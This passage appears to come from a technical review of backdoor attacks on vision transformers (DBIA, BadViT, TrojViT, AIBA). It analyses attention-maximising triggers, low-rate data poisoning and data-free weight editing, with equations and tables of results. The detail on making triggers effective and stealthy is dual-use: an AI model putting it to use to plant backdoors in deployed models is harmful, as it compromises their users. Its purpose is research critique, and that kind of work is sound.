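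$$o = p\,v_T + \sum_{j} w_j v_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1 - p$$

In the earlier four-patch example, the optimised trigger had a weight of 0.948, or about 95%, which leaves about 5% for the background.

If the same trigger appears on a different photograph with the same weight and value, the first term is unchanged and only the sum over the background differs. If no background value is longer than $V$, the output can change by at most $2(1-p)V$. That limit is $1.5V$ with equal attention on all four patches, and about $0.10V$ with a weight of 0.948 on the trigger. At the higher weight, photographs of a cat and a mountain therefore produce almost the same vector for the next layer if both carry the trigger.

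The later layers then only need to turn one vector into "matchstick". The trigger should work about equally well on an enlarged CIFAR-10 photograph and on one from ImageNet, so a backdoor planted with stand-in images should also work on the images the model normally sees.

### Why ordinary images might be spared

Lv and colleagues say less about why the trigger should also protect clean accuracy, but the arithmetic of a linear layer suggests a reason. Such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. Each training image changes $W$ by the product of an error vector and the layer's input for that image. If every stamped image produces nearly the same input $u$, the changes add up to approximately

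$$\Delta W \approx e\,u^{\top}$$

where $e$ combines the error vectors and the step size. An ordinary image with input $z$ then has its output changed by

$$\Delta W\, z \approx (u \cdot z)\, e$$

If $u$ and $z$ are perpendicular, the ordinary image's output doesn't change. If they have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, it changes a tenth as much as a stamped image's output.

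With a weak trigger, the inputs would mostly reflect the backgrounds. Training would then associate features of birds and ships with "matchstick", so the prediction for any ordinary photograph with similar features would also shift toward "matchstick".

This derivation also shows that capturing attention does not guarantee less interference. The vector $u$ must also differ from the vectors that ordinary images produce, and a trigger could draw attention while passing on a vector much like theirs. Nor does capturing attention prevent interference from changes to the biases, since they do not multiply the input. Raising the bias for "matchstick" favours that label on every image, with or without the trigger.

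In their 2023 paper, Lv and colleagues warn that a model may forget the background's features if it learns to link the trigger to the target class while ignoring the background, which would make it worse at classifying clean images. This seems to contradict the original argument, but the two accounts are compatible if the parameters that handle the background don't change. In DBIA, the attention is already on the trigger before training starts, and training does not alter the attention layers. The model doesn't have to learn to ignore backgrounds, as it would with a trigger that attracts little attention.

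### Small weights and large values

The 95% in the example is a share of the weights, which can be very different from a share of the output. Each patch contributes its weight multiplied by its value vector, and value vectors vary in length. A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a value vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of this product instead of the weight alone. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in the language model GPT-2, tokens that receive little attention can have much longer value vectors than the others.

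The same can happen in the four-patch example. Suppose the trigger's value has length 1, and the background values have length 20 and all point the same way. The trigger then contributes 0.95 and the background 1.04, so the background has the larger effect even though it gets only 5% of the attention. This corresponds to a large $V$ in the limit $2(1-p)V$.

Conversely, a patch can receive most of the attention and contribute almost nothing. An attention sink is a token that attracts disproportionate attention from many others, and sinks are common in models that nobody has attacked. In vision transformers they tend to be background patches near the edge of the image, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that sinks with similar attention maps can have very different effects. In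 one large vision transformer, DINOv2-G, some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Softmax attention weights must sum to one, so when an attention head has no useful update to make, it can place its weight on these sinks with little effect on the output. Other sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and sent nearly the same vector to every token that attended to them.

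Lv and colleagues' argument needs a trigger of the second sort, with value vectors long enough to affect the output, but their objective scores only the attention weights. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that high attention can come with a small contribution to the output. In several families of models that process images together with text, sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. In another model, Gemma-4, the same attention pattern supplied most of the output.

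DBIA's success shows that the trigger's values were not close to zero in every layer of ViT and DeiT. The class token in these models can receive information about the trigger only through attention, so a trigger with such values could not have activated the backdoor. The attack's success doesn't show how much of the class token's content came from the trigger and how much from the background.

### What the residual connections carry

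Residual connections preserve each token's earlier contents by adding attention's output to them. If every token attends almost entirely to the trigger, every token receives almost the same vector. Fesser and colleagues point out that adding an identical vector to all tokens leaves the differences between them unchanged. For example, a token that represented a cat's ear now represents a cat's ear plus the trigger's vector.

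This is less of a problem for ViT and DeiT because their classifier reads only the class token, which starts with no image content. If the trigger captures the class token's attention in every layer, little background information enters it. If the trigger captures its attention only in the last layer, the token has already collected background information in earlier layers, and the residual connection keeps that information in the token. This is a good reason to optimise attention rollout instead of the last layer's raw attention.

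The feed-forward networks can also amplify the small amount of background already in the class token. They can't bring in more, because they handle one token at a time. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that in an ordinary ViT the class token barely changes in the first few layers and then changes rapidly, mostly through these networks.

The argument is weakest for the Swin Transformer, which averages its final patch tokens to choose a label. Information from background patches can therefore reach the classifier through residual connections even if no token attends to those patches.

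### Limits on what training can change

DBIA also protects clean accuracy in ways that don't depend on the trigger. Training changes only a small set of neurons, selected for the size of their weights, in the linear layers after the last attention step. It also limits how far each weight can move from its original value, although the limit is loose enough for a weight to change sign. Lv and colleagues stopped training as soon as the model assigned more than 99% of the stamped stand-in images to the target class.

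All of these measures would limit the damage whatever the trigger looked like. For ImageNet, Lv and colleagues changed 2.68% of the parameters in ViT and 2.01% in DeiT. For Swin, they report 0.03% in their results table but 0.30% in their text.

### Results on three transformers

In 2021, Lv and colleagues tested DBIA on ViT, DeiT and Swin models for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In the table, "task images" are pictures from the dataset the model was built to classify, with the trigger added.

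| Model and task | Attention ratio | Success on stand-in images | Success on task images | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | 7.20 | 99.98% | 79.25% | 80.90% | 78.75% | 2.15 |
| DeiT, ImageNet | 15.16 | 100.00% | 97.38% | 82.72% | 81.57% | 1.15 |
| Swin, ImageNet | 1.38 | 99.15% | 98.20% | 82.36% | 81.10% | 1.26 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 4.74 | 100.00% | 99.94% | 99.35% | 96.64% | 2.71 |
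| DeiT, CIFAR-10 | 18.45 | 100.00% | 99.90% | 97.82% | 96.12% | 1.70 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 1.79 | 99.06% | 73.37% | 98.40% | 95.52% | 2.88 |

None of the models ended up giving every image the same label, which would have been the worst outcome of training on a single class. They still lost a noticeable amount of accuracy, especially on CIFAR-10, where they made few mistakes to begin with. ViT misclassified 0.65% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images before the attack and 3.36% afterwards, about five times as many.

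The success rates on stand-in images are all above 99% because training stopped only once they passed that level. Success on task images is more informative, since it shows whether the backdoor still works when the background changes. In four of the six cases, the two rates differ by less than three percentage points, which fits the idea of a nearly constant signal. But the rate falls by almost 21 points for ViT on ImageNet and by almost 26 for Swin on CIFAR-10, so the background clearly still mattered in those models.

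Swin's 73.37% also slightly overstates the attack's success. Before the attack, the model already labelled 9.70% of the stamped images as trucks, presumably because about a tenth of them showed trucks. If the backdoored model labelled all the real trucks correctly, its success rate on the other nine classes was about 70%.

The gaps may arise because the trigger captures less attention on task images than on the stand-ins. ImageNet photographs contain much more fine detail than enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, and some of that detail may draw attention away from the trigger. The published attention ratios cover only the stand-in images, so they can't confirm this.

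### More attention did not mean more success

The models with the highest attention ratios don't have the highest success rates, as they should if attention capture determined how well the attack worked. On ImageNet, Swin has by far the lowest ratio and the highest success rate on task images. ViT's ratio is five times as high as Swin's, but its success rate is about 19 percentage points lower. Swin's ratio is higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, but its success rate is 25 points lower.

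Some of this may be a measurement effect, because Swin's raw attention and the other models' rollout are not on comparable scales. Comparing ViT with DeiT avoids that problem. DeiT has the higher ratio and the smaller accuracy loss on both tasks. Its backdoor succeeds much more often than ViT's on ImageNet and equally often on CIFAR-10. These results agree with the argument, but the two models also differ in their training and in the share of parameters that DBIA changed.

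Lv and colleagues attribute DeiT's fast training to its high ratio. On ImageNet, DeiT took 16 seconds, compared with 449 for ViT. But Swin took only 60 seconds despite a much lower ratio. On CIFAR-10, models with higher ratios did train faster, with DeiT taking 4 seconds, ViT 157 and Swin 195.

### Was it the trigger or the limits on training?

Lv and colleagues' 2021 paper reports results only for the complete DBIA method. Clean accuracy may have fallen only slightly because of the trigger, the restricted parameter changes, early stopping, or all of them together. To find out which part protects clean accuracy, researchers would need an ablation, which removes one component at a time. They could run two tests that the paper doesn't include, first planting an ordinary coloured square under the same training limits, and then planting the attention-maximising trigger without those limits.

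The closest test to the missing one is Zheng and colleagues' ablation of their own attack, TrojViT, on DeiT-S. They kept the number of modified weights at 384 and varied how they optimised the trigger. With only the target-class term, clean accuracy was 77.49% and the attack success rate was 96.84%. Adding the attention term raised these to 79.23% and 99.98%. The unaltered model's accuracy was 79.47%, so the attention term reduced the drop in clean accuracy from 1.98 percentage points to 0.24. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the attention term matters most for keeping clean accuracy high.

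This is real support for the idea that capturing attention reduces damage from training. But TrojViT's attacker has a few hundred images from the model's actual task, and the training includes them without the trigger as well as with it. The model therefore has a direct reason to keep classifying ordinary images correctly. Whether attention capture would help as much with stand-in images that all have one label is a separate question. (Another open question, for which researchers need causal tests, is whether the attention itself makes the trigger work.)

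### Later tests of DBIA

Several later papers include DBIA in their comparisons, but some of the figures are not independent. For DBIA on DeiT-S, Zheng and colleagues list a success rate of 97.38%, up from 0.08% before the attack, and an accuracy loss of 1.15 points. Lv and colleagues reported the same three figures for a DeiT model with a different starting accuracy, so Zheng and colleagues probably reused them without rerunning the attack.

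*PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be a new test of DBIA on ViT-Base, with a success rate of 100% on all four datasets. Clean accuracy fell by 3.01 points on ImageNet, 1.40 on a ten-class subset of it, 1.49 on CIFAR-10 and 1.85 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet loss is larger than the 2.15 points reported in 2021, but the success rate is much higher than the earlier 79.25%. The ImageNet baseline is a little uncertain, because three other attacks in the comparison left the model more accurate than the unattacked one. Liu and colleagues also don't say in the main text whether they trained with stand-in images. If they used images from the task itself, the perfect success rates don't show that the backdoor carries over from one kind of background to another.

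Liu and colleagues also moved DBIA's trigger around the image one patch at a time, through 144 positions. Its average success rate across them was 51.27% on CIFAR-100 but only 2.33% on ImageNet, about what a trigger would score if it worked perfectly in three or four positions and nowhere else. Whatever signal the later layers learned to recognise on ImageNet, it depended heavily on the trigger's position.

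The group behind DBIA has since found another way to protect clean accuracy, and it doesn't require a trigger that captures attention. In the 2023 method, part of the stand-in dataset stays unstamped, and training keeps the model's outputs on those images close to what they were before:

$$\min_{f'}\; \sum_{\text{unstamped}} L\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{stamped}} L\big(f'(x'),\, y_t\big)$$

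Here $f$ is the original model, $f'$ is the backdoored one, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The original model's outputs replace the missing labels. Answering "matchstick" every time no longer works, because it would produce a large error on the unstamped images. The trigger can be a plain coloured square.

On a ViT for ImageNet, Lv and colleagues report a 100% success rate with this method, compared with 79.25% for DBIA. Training could change nearly all of the model's layers, so the method also avoided DBIA's tight restriction on parameters. However, the trigger was somewhat larger, at 6.25% of the image. The advantage in clean accuracy is uncertain because the paper gives ViT's accuracy loss as 0.34, 0.43 and 1.97 points in different places, against 1.90 for DBIA. A more recent attack, *DF-LoGiT*, edits a vision transformer's weights directly and needs no training images of any kind.

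## What does it gain over an ordinary trigger?

Yuan and colleagues compared BadViT's optimised trigger with a white square of the same size, placing each in the top left patch. They fine-tuned DeiT-T on ImageNet for one epoch (a single pass through the training images). The conditions were easier than DBIA's because most of the training images were clean ImageNet photographs with their true labels.

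### How few images are enough

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, which gives the approximate numbers of stamped images in the second column.

| Poisoning rate | Stamped images | Success, optimised trigger | Success, white square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 128,000 | 100.00% | 96.29% |
| 4% | 51,200 | 100.00% | 95.64% |
| 3% | 38,400 | 100.00% | 95.34% |
| 2% | 25,600 | 100.00% | 94.19% |
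| 1% | 12,800 | 100.00% | 0.02% |
| 0.2% | 2,560 | 95.25% | 0.02% |

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the optimised trigger gained less than four percentage points over a white square. At 1%, it worked every time, while the white square had no effect. It also did slightly better with 2,560 stamped images than the white square did with 25,600.

Training lasted one epoch, so the poisoning rate also determined how often the model saw the trigger. The experiment therefore measures how quickly the model learns the association. With more epochs, a model might still learn the white square from 1% of the images, because it would see the trigger more often.

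The sudden failure between 2% and 1% looks odd, but a simplified model of learning can produce one. Suppose the strength of the backdoor is the product of two quantities. The first, $a$, is how much information about the trigger reaches the class token, and the second, $b$, is how strongly the classifier connects that information with the target class. Training improves each in proportion to the other, because better reading of a signal helps only if the signal arrives, and the reverse:

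$$\frac{da}{dt} = b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a$$

Here $t$ is the amount of training on stamped images. If $b$ starts at zero and $a$ at $a_0$, the strength of the backdoor is

$$ab = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_0^2 \sinh(2t)$$

The function $\sinh(2t)$ soon grows almost exponentially. If a plain trigger starts with $a_0 = 0.01$, the backdoor reaches a strength of 1 at $t \approx 5.3$, but its strength is only 0.005 halfway there. Halving the number of examples can therefore leave a backdoor with almost no strength. A trigger that starts with $a_0 = 1$, because the model already attends to it, reaches a strength of 1 at $t \approx 0.72$, about seven times sooner.

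These starting values are only illustrative, and Yuan and colleagues measured neither quantity. The way researchers count successes makes the threshold even sharper, because an image counts only when the target class scores higher than every other label. The model may therefore have made some progress at 1% that the success rate doesn't show.

### Trigger size and visibility

The optimised trigger still works when it is much smaller than a patch. Yuan and colleagues shrank it to 4 by 4 pixels, and it had a 99.87% success rate with no loss of clean accuracy. A white square of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 64 times the area, reached 97.52%.

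Alignment with the patch grid also affected how well plain squares worked. When Yuan and colleagues moved the 16-pixel white square so that it straddled four patches, its success rate on DeiT-T fell from 96.29% to 91.07%, and clean accuracy fell from 70.82% to 67.62%.

The optimised trigger was also tested in fainter versions, made by limiting how far its pixels could change and blending it into the image. Under the tightest limit on individual pixels, its success rate was still 98.05%, higher than that of the opaque white square.

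However, the faint versions activated a backdoor trained with the full-strength trigger in at most 0.53% of images. When the backdoor was trained with the faintest version instead, two stronger versions from the same family activated it more than 96% of the time, but the full-strength trigger did so only 10.85% of the time. The model had evidently learned particular patterns, so a different pattern optimised for attention would not necessarily activate the backdoor.

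### Longer training and several target classes

One epoch of training was enough for the attack to reach a 100% success rate on all three sizes of DeiT. Further training did not help the attacker and lowered clean accuracy. After ten epochs at a 10% poisoning rate, clean accuracy was 4.39 points below the original on DeiT-T, 7.32 points on DeiT-S and 5.13 points on DeiT-B.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting to the target class. They don't report results for a model fine-tuned for ten epochs on clean images alone, so some of the loss may come from the extra fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

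A single model can hold several of these backdoors. Yuan and colleagues optimised three triggers for different positions on DeiT-T and assigned them to the classes "bullfrog", "husky" and "paper towel". The success rates were 99.98%, 99.97% and 99.84%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than before the attack. They did not repeat the test with three plain patches.

### Moving the trigger to another dataset

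A trigger optimised on ImageNet also works for models that perform other tasks. Yuan and colleagues replaced DeiT-T's final classifier and fine-tuned the model for two epochs on each of three smaller datasets: photographs of cats and dogs, CIFAR-10, and STL10, the last two with ten classes each. They reused the ImageNet trigger but poisoned each new training set, so the pattern carried over, not an existing backdoor. When they poisoned 10% of the training images and changed those images' labels, the attack's success rate was 100% on all three datasets.

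The attack also worked with correct labels. This is normally harder because, if every stamped picture in the "cat" class really shows a cat, the model can learn the class from the animal instead of the trigger. Yuan and colleagues stamped only images from the target class. With the trigger on a tenth of them, the success rates were 99.96% for cats and dogs, 95.71% for CIFAR-10 and 96.39% for STL10. In the ten-class datasets, that is only about 1% of all the training images.

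Putting the trigger on every image in the class gave success rates near 100% but ruined the model's ability to recognise that class without the trigger. Accuracy on cats and dogs fell to 48.39%, about the level of guessing. On STL10, accuracy was already down to 90.67% at the lowest poisoning rate, compared with 98.54% in the test with changed labels, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

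These experiments also don't compare the optimised trigger with a plain white square, so they show that it works with correct labels but not how much better it is.

### What TrojViT gains from attention

TrojViT needs far smaller changes to the model than most backdoor attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested it on ViT-Base, three sizes of DeiT, and Swin-Base. On ImageNet, success rates ranged from 98.72% to 99.96%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.28 to 0.70 points. The attack changed between 130 and 292 weights in each model. On CIFAR-10, success rates were at least 99.56%, and accuracy fell by at most 0.68 points.

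The trigger is partly an adversarial patch, so it had some effect even before any weights changed. At that stage it produced the target class on 38.98% of ImageNet pictures with DeiT-T, but on only 6.12% with DeiT-B. The final success rates were similar, so a high starting rate was not essential.

Zheng and colleagues also applied two attacks designed for CNNs, TBT and ProFlip, to DeiT-S. TBT changed 384 weights and reached a success rate of 94.69%, but clean accuracy fell by about 10.5 points. ProFlip changed 320 weights and reached 95.87%, with a loss of about 8.9 points. TrojViT reached 99.96% with a loss of 0.28 points. The attacks differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

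Zheng and colleagues' results may also include something close to a plain trigger. They list an attack from *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022), which tested both plain patches and patterns spread over the whole image. They describe the trigger as confined to one area, so it was presumably a plain patch. The attack changed about 410,000 weights, succeeded 98.53% of the time, and reduced accuracy by 1.99 points.

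The ablation on DeiT-S that compared triggers with and without the attention term also varied that term's weight, $\lambda$, while always changing 384 of the model's weights:

| Weight on attention, $\lambda$ | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.84% | 77.49% |
| 0.01 | 97.85% | 77.64% |
| 0.1 | 99.91% | 79.03% |
| 1 | 99.98% | 79.23% |
| 10 | 99.89% | 79.17% |
| 100 | 99.86% | 79.16% |

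Most of the benefit appears by $\lambda = 0.1$, and the results then barely change over a thousandfold range, so an attacker would not have to balance the two terms precisely. Even in the last row, the trigger isn't optimised for attention alone, because the gradient correction still protects progress on the target class.

The trigger is optimised for the target class even when $\lambda = 0$, so the table measures what attention adds to an already specialised trigger.

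Capturing attention in only some layers was much less effective. When Zheng and colleagues applied the attention term to the first layer alone, the success rate was 67.97%. It fell to 59.48% with the first four layers, then rose to 93.59% with ten and 99.96% with all twelve. Of these, only the twelve-layer result was higher than the 96.84% they got without the attention term.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the twelve-layer result matches the version of the attack that changes 213 weights instead of 384. But in the full attack, that reduction lowered the result by only 0.02 points. TrojViT changes weights near the end of the model, so a trigger that is prominent early but fades later may have little influence by the time it reaches those weights.

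Clean accuracy behaved differently. It was already 79.05% with one layer, close to its value with all twelve.

### A smaller gap on DeiT-B

*Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) reports attack results for DeiT-B on ImageNet with a 10% poisoning rate and one epoch of training. The success rates were 96.03% for the plain BadNets patch, 97.38% for DBIA, 98.98% for TrojViT and 99.76% for BadViT.

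The TrojViT and DBIA figures were probably taken from earlier papers rather than measured again. The TrojViT success rate and final accuracy are exactly those that Zheng and colleagues reported for DeiT-B, and the DBIA success rate and accuracy loss match those that Lv and colleagues reported in 2021.

The remaining useful comparison is between BadViT and BadNets. BadViT leads by 3.73 points, almost the same as its 3.71-point lead on DeiT-T at the same poisoning rate. It also reduced accuracy less, by 0.76 points compared with 1.38 for BadNets. Wang and colleagues used the faint version of BadViT, so the visible one might have done slightly better.

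In the paper that introduced AIBA, that attack did best of all, with a success rate of 99.97% and an accuracy loss of 0.26 points. AIBA adds a faint pattern to the 24 patches that already receive the most attention, rather than trying to draw more, and optimises that pattern for the target class while the model trains. An attacker can therefore get the same benefits without drawing extra attention, although AIBA's trigger covers about 12% of the image and BadViT's only 0.5%.

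### Equal success, different accuracy

The plain patch did much better in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. They attacked ViT-Base on four datasets, with a default of 20 epochs and poisoning rates of 1% for ImageNet and 2% for the others. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the loss of clean accuracy in points, which is negative if accuracy rose.

| Dataset | Plain patch (BadNets) | BadViT | TrojViT |
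|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.93%, 7.11 | 99.85%, −0.65 | 99.68%, −1.67 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 99.80%, 7.80 | 100.00%, 0.80 | 99.60%, 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.67%, 3.23 | 100.00%, 4.87 | 99.99%, 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.77%, 5.37 | 99.90%, 3.96 | 99.97%, 0.62 |

On ImageNet, the plain patch had a slightly higher success rate than either optimised trigger. It trailed by more than half a point only on CIFAR-100. Its disadvantage was lower clean accuracy, which fell by more than seven points on both versions of ImageNet.

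This fits the idea that a model must change more to learn a trigger it initially ignores, but the pattern is inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, BadViT lost more accuracy than the plain patch. DBIA also maximises attention and still lost three points on ImageNet. TrojViT lost the least accuracy on all four datasets, but it differs from the others in more than its trigger.

Liu and colleagues found a much larger difference when they moved the trigger to other patches after training. Averaged over 196 positions on ImageNet, the plain patch succeeded 1.17% of the time and BadViT 99.83%. On the other datasets the plain patch averaged between 11% and 15%, while BadViT stayed above 99.8%.

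Liu and colleagues attribute BadViT's result to how strongly its trigger alters the pixels, and in a separate experiment, stronger patterns did work in more positions. But strength alone can't explain the gap on the ten-class subset of ImageNet, where BadViT averaged 100% across positions and the plain patch averaged 14.27%, even though both altered the images by almost the same amount.

A trigger also doesn't need to maximise attention to work in many places. A random pattern that replaced the central patch during training averaged 99.30% across positions. This may be partly because it was trained at the centre instead of in a corner, since Liu and colleagues found that one faint corner trigger worked only along its own row and column.

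### Why the plain patch fails in one study and succeeds in another

At a 1% poisoning rate on ImageNet, the plain patch succeeded 0.02% of the time in Yuan and colleagues' experiment and 99.93% of the time in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The experiments differ in model size and training length, among other things.

| Study | Model | Poisoning rate | Epochs | Plain patch | BadViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
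| Yuan and colleagues | DeiT-T | 10% | 1 | 96.29% | 100.00% |
| Yuan and colleagues | DeiT-S | 10% | 1 | 96.30% | 100.00% |
| Wang and colleagues | DeiT-B | 10% | 1 | 96.03% | 99.76% |
| Yuan and colleagues | DeiT-T | 2% | 1 | 94.19% | 100.00% |
| Yuan and colleagues | DeiT-T | 1% | 1 | 0.02% | 100.00% |
| Liu and colleagues | ViT-Base | 1% | 20 | 99.93% | 99.85% |

Model size makes almost no difference at a 10% poisoning rate, where the plain patch reached about 96% on all three DeiT models. It may matter more when fewer images are stamped. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested the BadNets attack on three sizes of ViT. The attack failed on the tiny and small models at a 1% poisoning rate, so the experimenters raised the rate to 10%. They mention no such failure on the base model, the size that Liu and colleagues used.

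Training length alone could explain the difference, even if model size had no effect. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the white square failed after about 12,800 exposures to stamped images and worked after about 25,600. Training on 1.28 million images for 20 epochs at a 1% poisoning rate would give about 256,000 exposures. However, Liu and colleagues list only 128,000 ImageNet images in their account of computing requirements. If they also used that smaller set for the comparison, the number would be 25,600, the same as in the successful 2% run.

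Counting exposures is a rough method because clean images also change the model's parameters, and they outnumbered stamped ones by 99 to 1 at the lower poisoning rate. Liu and colleagues also used a higher learning rate and a model with different initial training, and their plain patch may not have been a white square. Neither group reports testing the white square on DeiT-T at a 1% poisoning rate for 20 epochs, which would separate the effect of training length from that of model size.

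The longer training may also have contributed to the plain patch's loss of accuracy. But if BadViT was also trained for 20 epochs, that can't be the whole explanation, because BadViT lost no accuracy on ImageNet. Yuan and colleagues did find that BadViT lost accuracy with ten epochs of training, but they used a poisoning rate ten times as high.

An attention-maximising trigger helps most clearly when the attacker can alter few images and training is short, although the evidence that a plain patch fails completely on ImageNet comes from one small model. When a tenth of the images are poisoned, the advantage shrinks to about four percentage points in attack success rate. It can vanish with enough training, and an attacker who controls the training can train for longer. The remaining reason to optimise the trigger would then be to protect accuracy on clean images, which it did on ImageNet but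 not on every dataset.

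## Does the method work on other architectures?

Lv and colleagues also tried DBIA on two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and it worked badly on both. These networks have no attention map to optimise, so they used Grad-CAM-style heat maps instead. On ResNet-50, the backdoor worked on 33.65% of images stamped with the trigger, and clean accuracy fell from 73.90% to 61.55%. On VGG19, it worked on 33.20%, and clean accuracy fell from 71.65% to 53.65%. In the transformer experiments, clean accuracy never fell by more than 2.88 points.

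### Why the attack failed on convolutional networks

Lv and colleagues blame the heat maps, which they consider a poorer guide to a CNN than attention is to a transformer. Some later evidence supports this view. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues planted backdoors in ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, then drew heat maps for images that the trigger had caused the models to misclassify. For ViT-Base, a gradient-based version of rollout highlighted the trigger. For ResNet-50, the brightest region of the Grad-CAM map missed it. Optimising a trigger against such a map may therefore improve the map without making the trigger more influential.

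But even a perfectly faithful heat map would not help the attacker the way an attention map does. A transformer uses its attention weights to compute its answer, while researchers calculate a heat map after the network has answered.

The difference shows in the last step of ResNet-50. The network reduces a 224-pixel image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a feature vector $F_i$, and averages them. An attention layer also averages, but with weights that depend on the image $x$:

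$$\text{ResNet-50: } \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i} F_i \qquad\qquad \text{attention: } \sum_{i} w_i(x)\, v_i$$

Every cell in ResNet-50 has a weight of about 2%, whatever the picture contains. DBIA's 48-pixel trigger, placed in a corner, overlaps four cells, which together have about 8% of the weight. No choice of pixels can change that. The trigger can gain influence only by producing larger feature values, and the background's values still enter the average at full weight. If all the vectors pointed the same way, those in the four cells would have to be about 214 times as long as the others to supply 95% of the total. (The real figure would be lower, because each cell responds to a much larger area than its own square, so the trigger affects more than four cells.)

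For this network, Grad-CAM is actually exact in one respect. The final layer is linear, so the score for class $c$ is a bias plus one term per cell:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{i}\Big(\frac{1}{49}\sum_k u^c_k\, F^k_i\Big)$$

where $u^c_k$ is the final layer's weight on feature $k$. If the map comes from the last convolutional layer, it shows the term in brackets for each cell, with negative values set to zero. It therefore describes correctly how the cells add up to the score. What it can get wrong is where in the photograph a cell's evidence came from, which is also the weakness of raw attention in deep layers. Raising the map on the trigger adds evidence for class $c$ there but leaves the evidence from the background in place. That makes the missing competition between trigger and background a better explanation than unfaithful heat maps, at least for ResNet-50.

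No one has directly tested either explanation. Lv and colleagues don't report how much of the heat map their CNN triggers captured, so the triggers may have been weak. The training stage may also be a cause. In transformers, DBIA changes linear layers that follow the last attention step, but ResNet-50 has only one linear layer, the classifier. Training that layer on images that are all labelled "matchstick" could easily make the network favour that label whatever the image shows.

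CNNs can also be backdoored using unrelated images. Lv, Yue and colleagues achieved success rates near 100% with their 2023 data-free method, which has no attention term, on CNNs and transformers, and also on models for text, tables and image generation.

### Swin's windows

The Swin Transformer has attention weights, but most of its layers limit which tokens can attend to a trigger. It starts by turning each patch of 4 by 4 pixels into a token and grouping the tokens into windows of 7 by 7. Each token attends only to tokens in its own window. The window boundaries shift in every second layer, which lets information pass between neighboring windows. Between stages, the model merges each block of four tokens into one, so each window covers more of the image.

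The table shows how this limits attention to a 48-pixel trigger in the corner of a 224-pixel image, in layers with unshifted windows. Tokens in windows without the trigger do not attend to it, so the trigger's average attention cannot exceed the share of tokens in windows that contain any part of it.

| Stage | Token grid | Windows | Windows containing part of the trigger | Highest possible average attention |
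|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 4 | 6.25% |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 16 | 1 | 6.25% |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In ViT and DeiT, the limit is 100% in every layer. A method that sums attention over all layers, as BadViT does, could therefore gain much less on Swin.

The windows don't directly explain DBIA's low attention ratio of 1.38, however. Lv and colleagues optimised attention in the last block, where one window covers the whole image. The lack of a class token is a more likely cause. In ViT, the trigger mainly has to attract the class token's query. In Swin's last block it has to attract the queries of all 49 tokens, which represent different parts of the picture. Swin also adds a learned amount to each attention score according to how far apart two tokens are, and a trigger's pixels can't alter that amount. (The missing class token affects defenders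 too, since some detectors read that token's attention.)

A low share of attention did not protect Swin, since both DBIA and TrojViT worked on it.

### LeViT

LeViT first uses four convolutional layers to reduce the image to a 14 by 14 grid of tokens. Attention layers then relate all the tokens on the grid, which shrinks to 4 by 4 by the end. Like Swin, LeViT averages its final tokens instead of using a class token, but it doesn't restrict attention to windows.

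Yuan and colleagues tested BadViT's optimised trigger on three sizes of LeViT, and the success rate was 100% on each. Clean accuracy fell by 1.41, 1.48 and 1.24 points, compared with at most 0.74 on the three DeiT models. So a trigger can work on a model like LeViT, which has no class token and passes the image through several convolutional layers first. After those layers, each token on LeViT's first grid draws on an area of 31 by 31 pixels that overlaps its neighbours' areas, so a 16-pixel trigger affects several tokens.

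The LeViT experiment shows that the optimised trigger works on a hybrid model. It has no plain-patch control, so it doesn't show that the optimisation was necessary.

### Plain triggers on DeiT and ResNet

Yuan and colleagues also compared transformers with CNNs directly, using unoptimised triggers. They fine-tuned two DeiT and two ResNet models on ImageNet for one epoch with a 10% poisoning rate. The first trigger was a white 16-pixel square that exactly filled one patch. The second was the same square, moved 8 pixels right and down so that it covered a quarter of each of four patches. The third was a cartoon blended over the whole image, at 2% or 4% strength in training and 20% in testing. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

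| Model | Aligned square | Square across four patches | Blended, 2% | Blended, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.53%, 1.21 | 92.43%, 0.72 | 94.83%, 10.42 | 99.22%, 2.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.08%, 2.95 | 94.58%, 2.88 | 94.73%, 6.97 | 99.89%, 3.31 |
| DeiT-T | 96.29%, 1.20 | 91.07%, 4.40 | 21.21%, 0.64 | 91.48%, 0.24 |
| DeiT-S | 96.30%, 0.56 | 94.04%, 1.39 | 21.64%, 0.85 | 94.81%, 0.40 |

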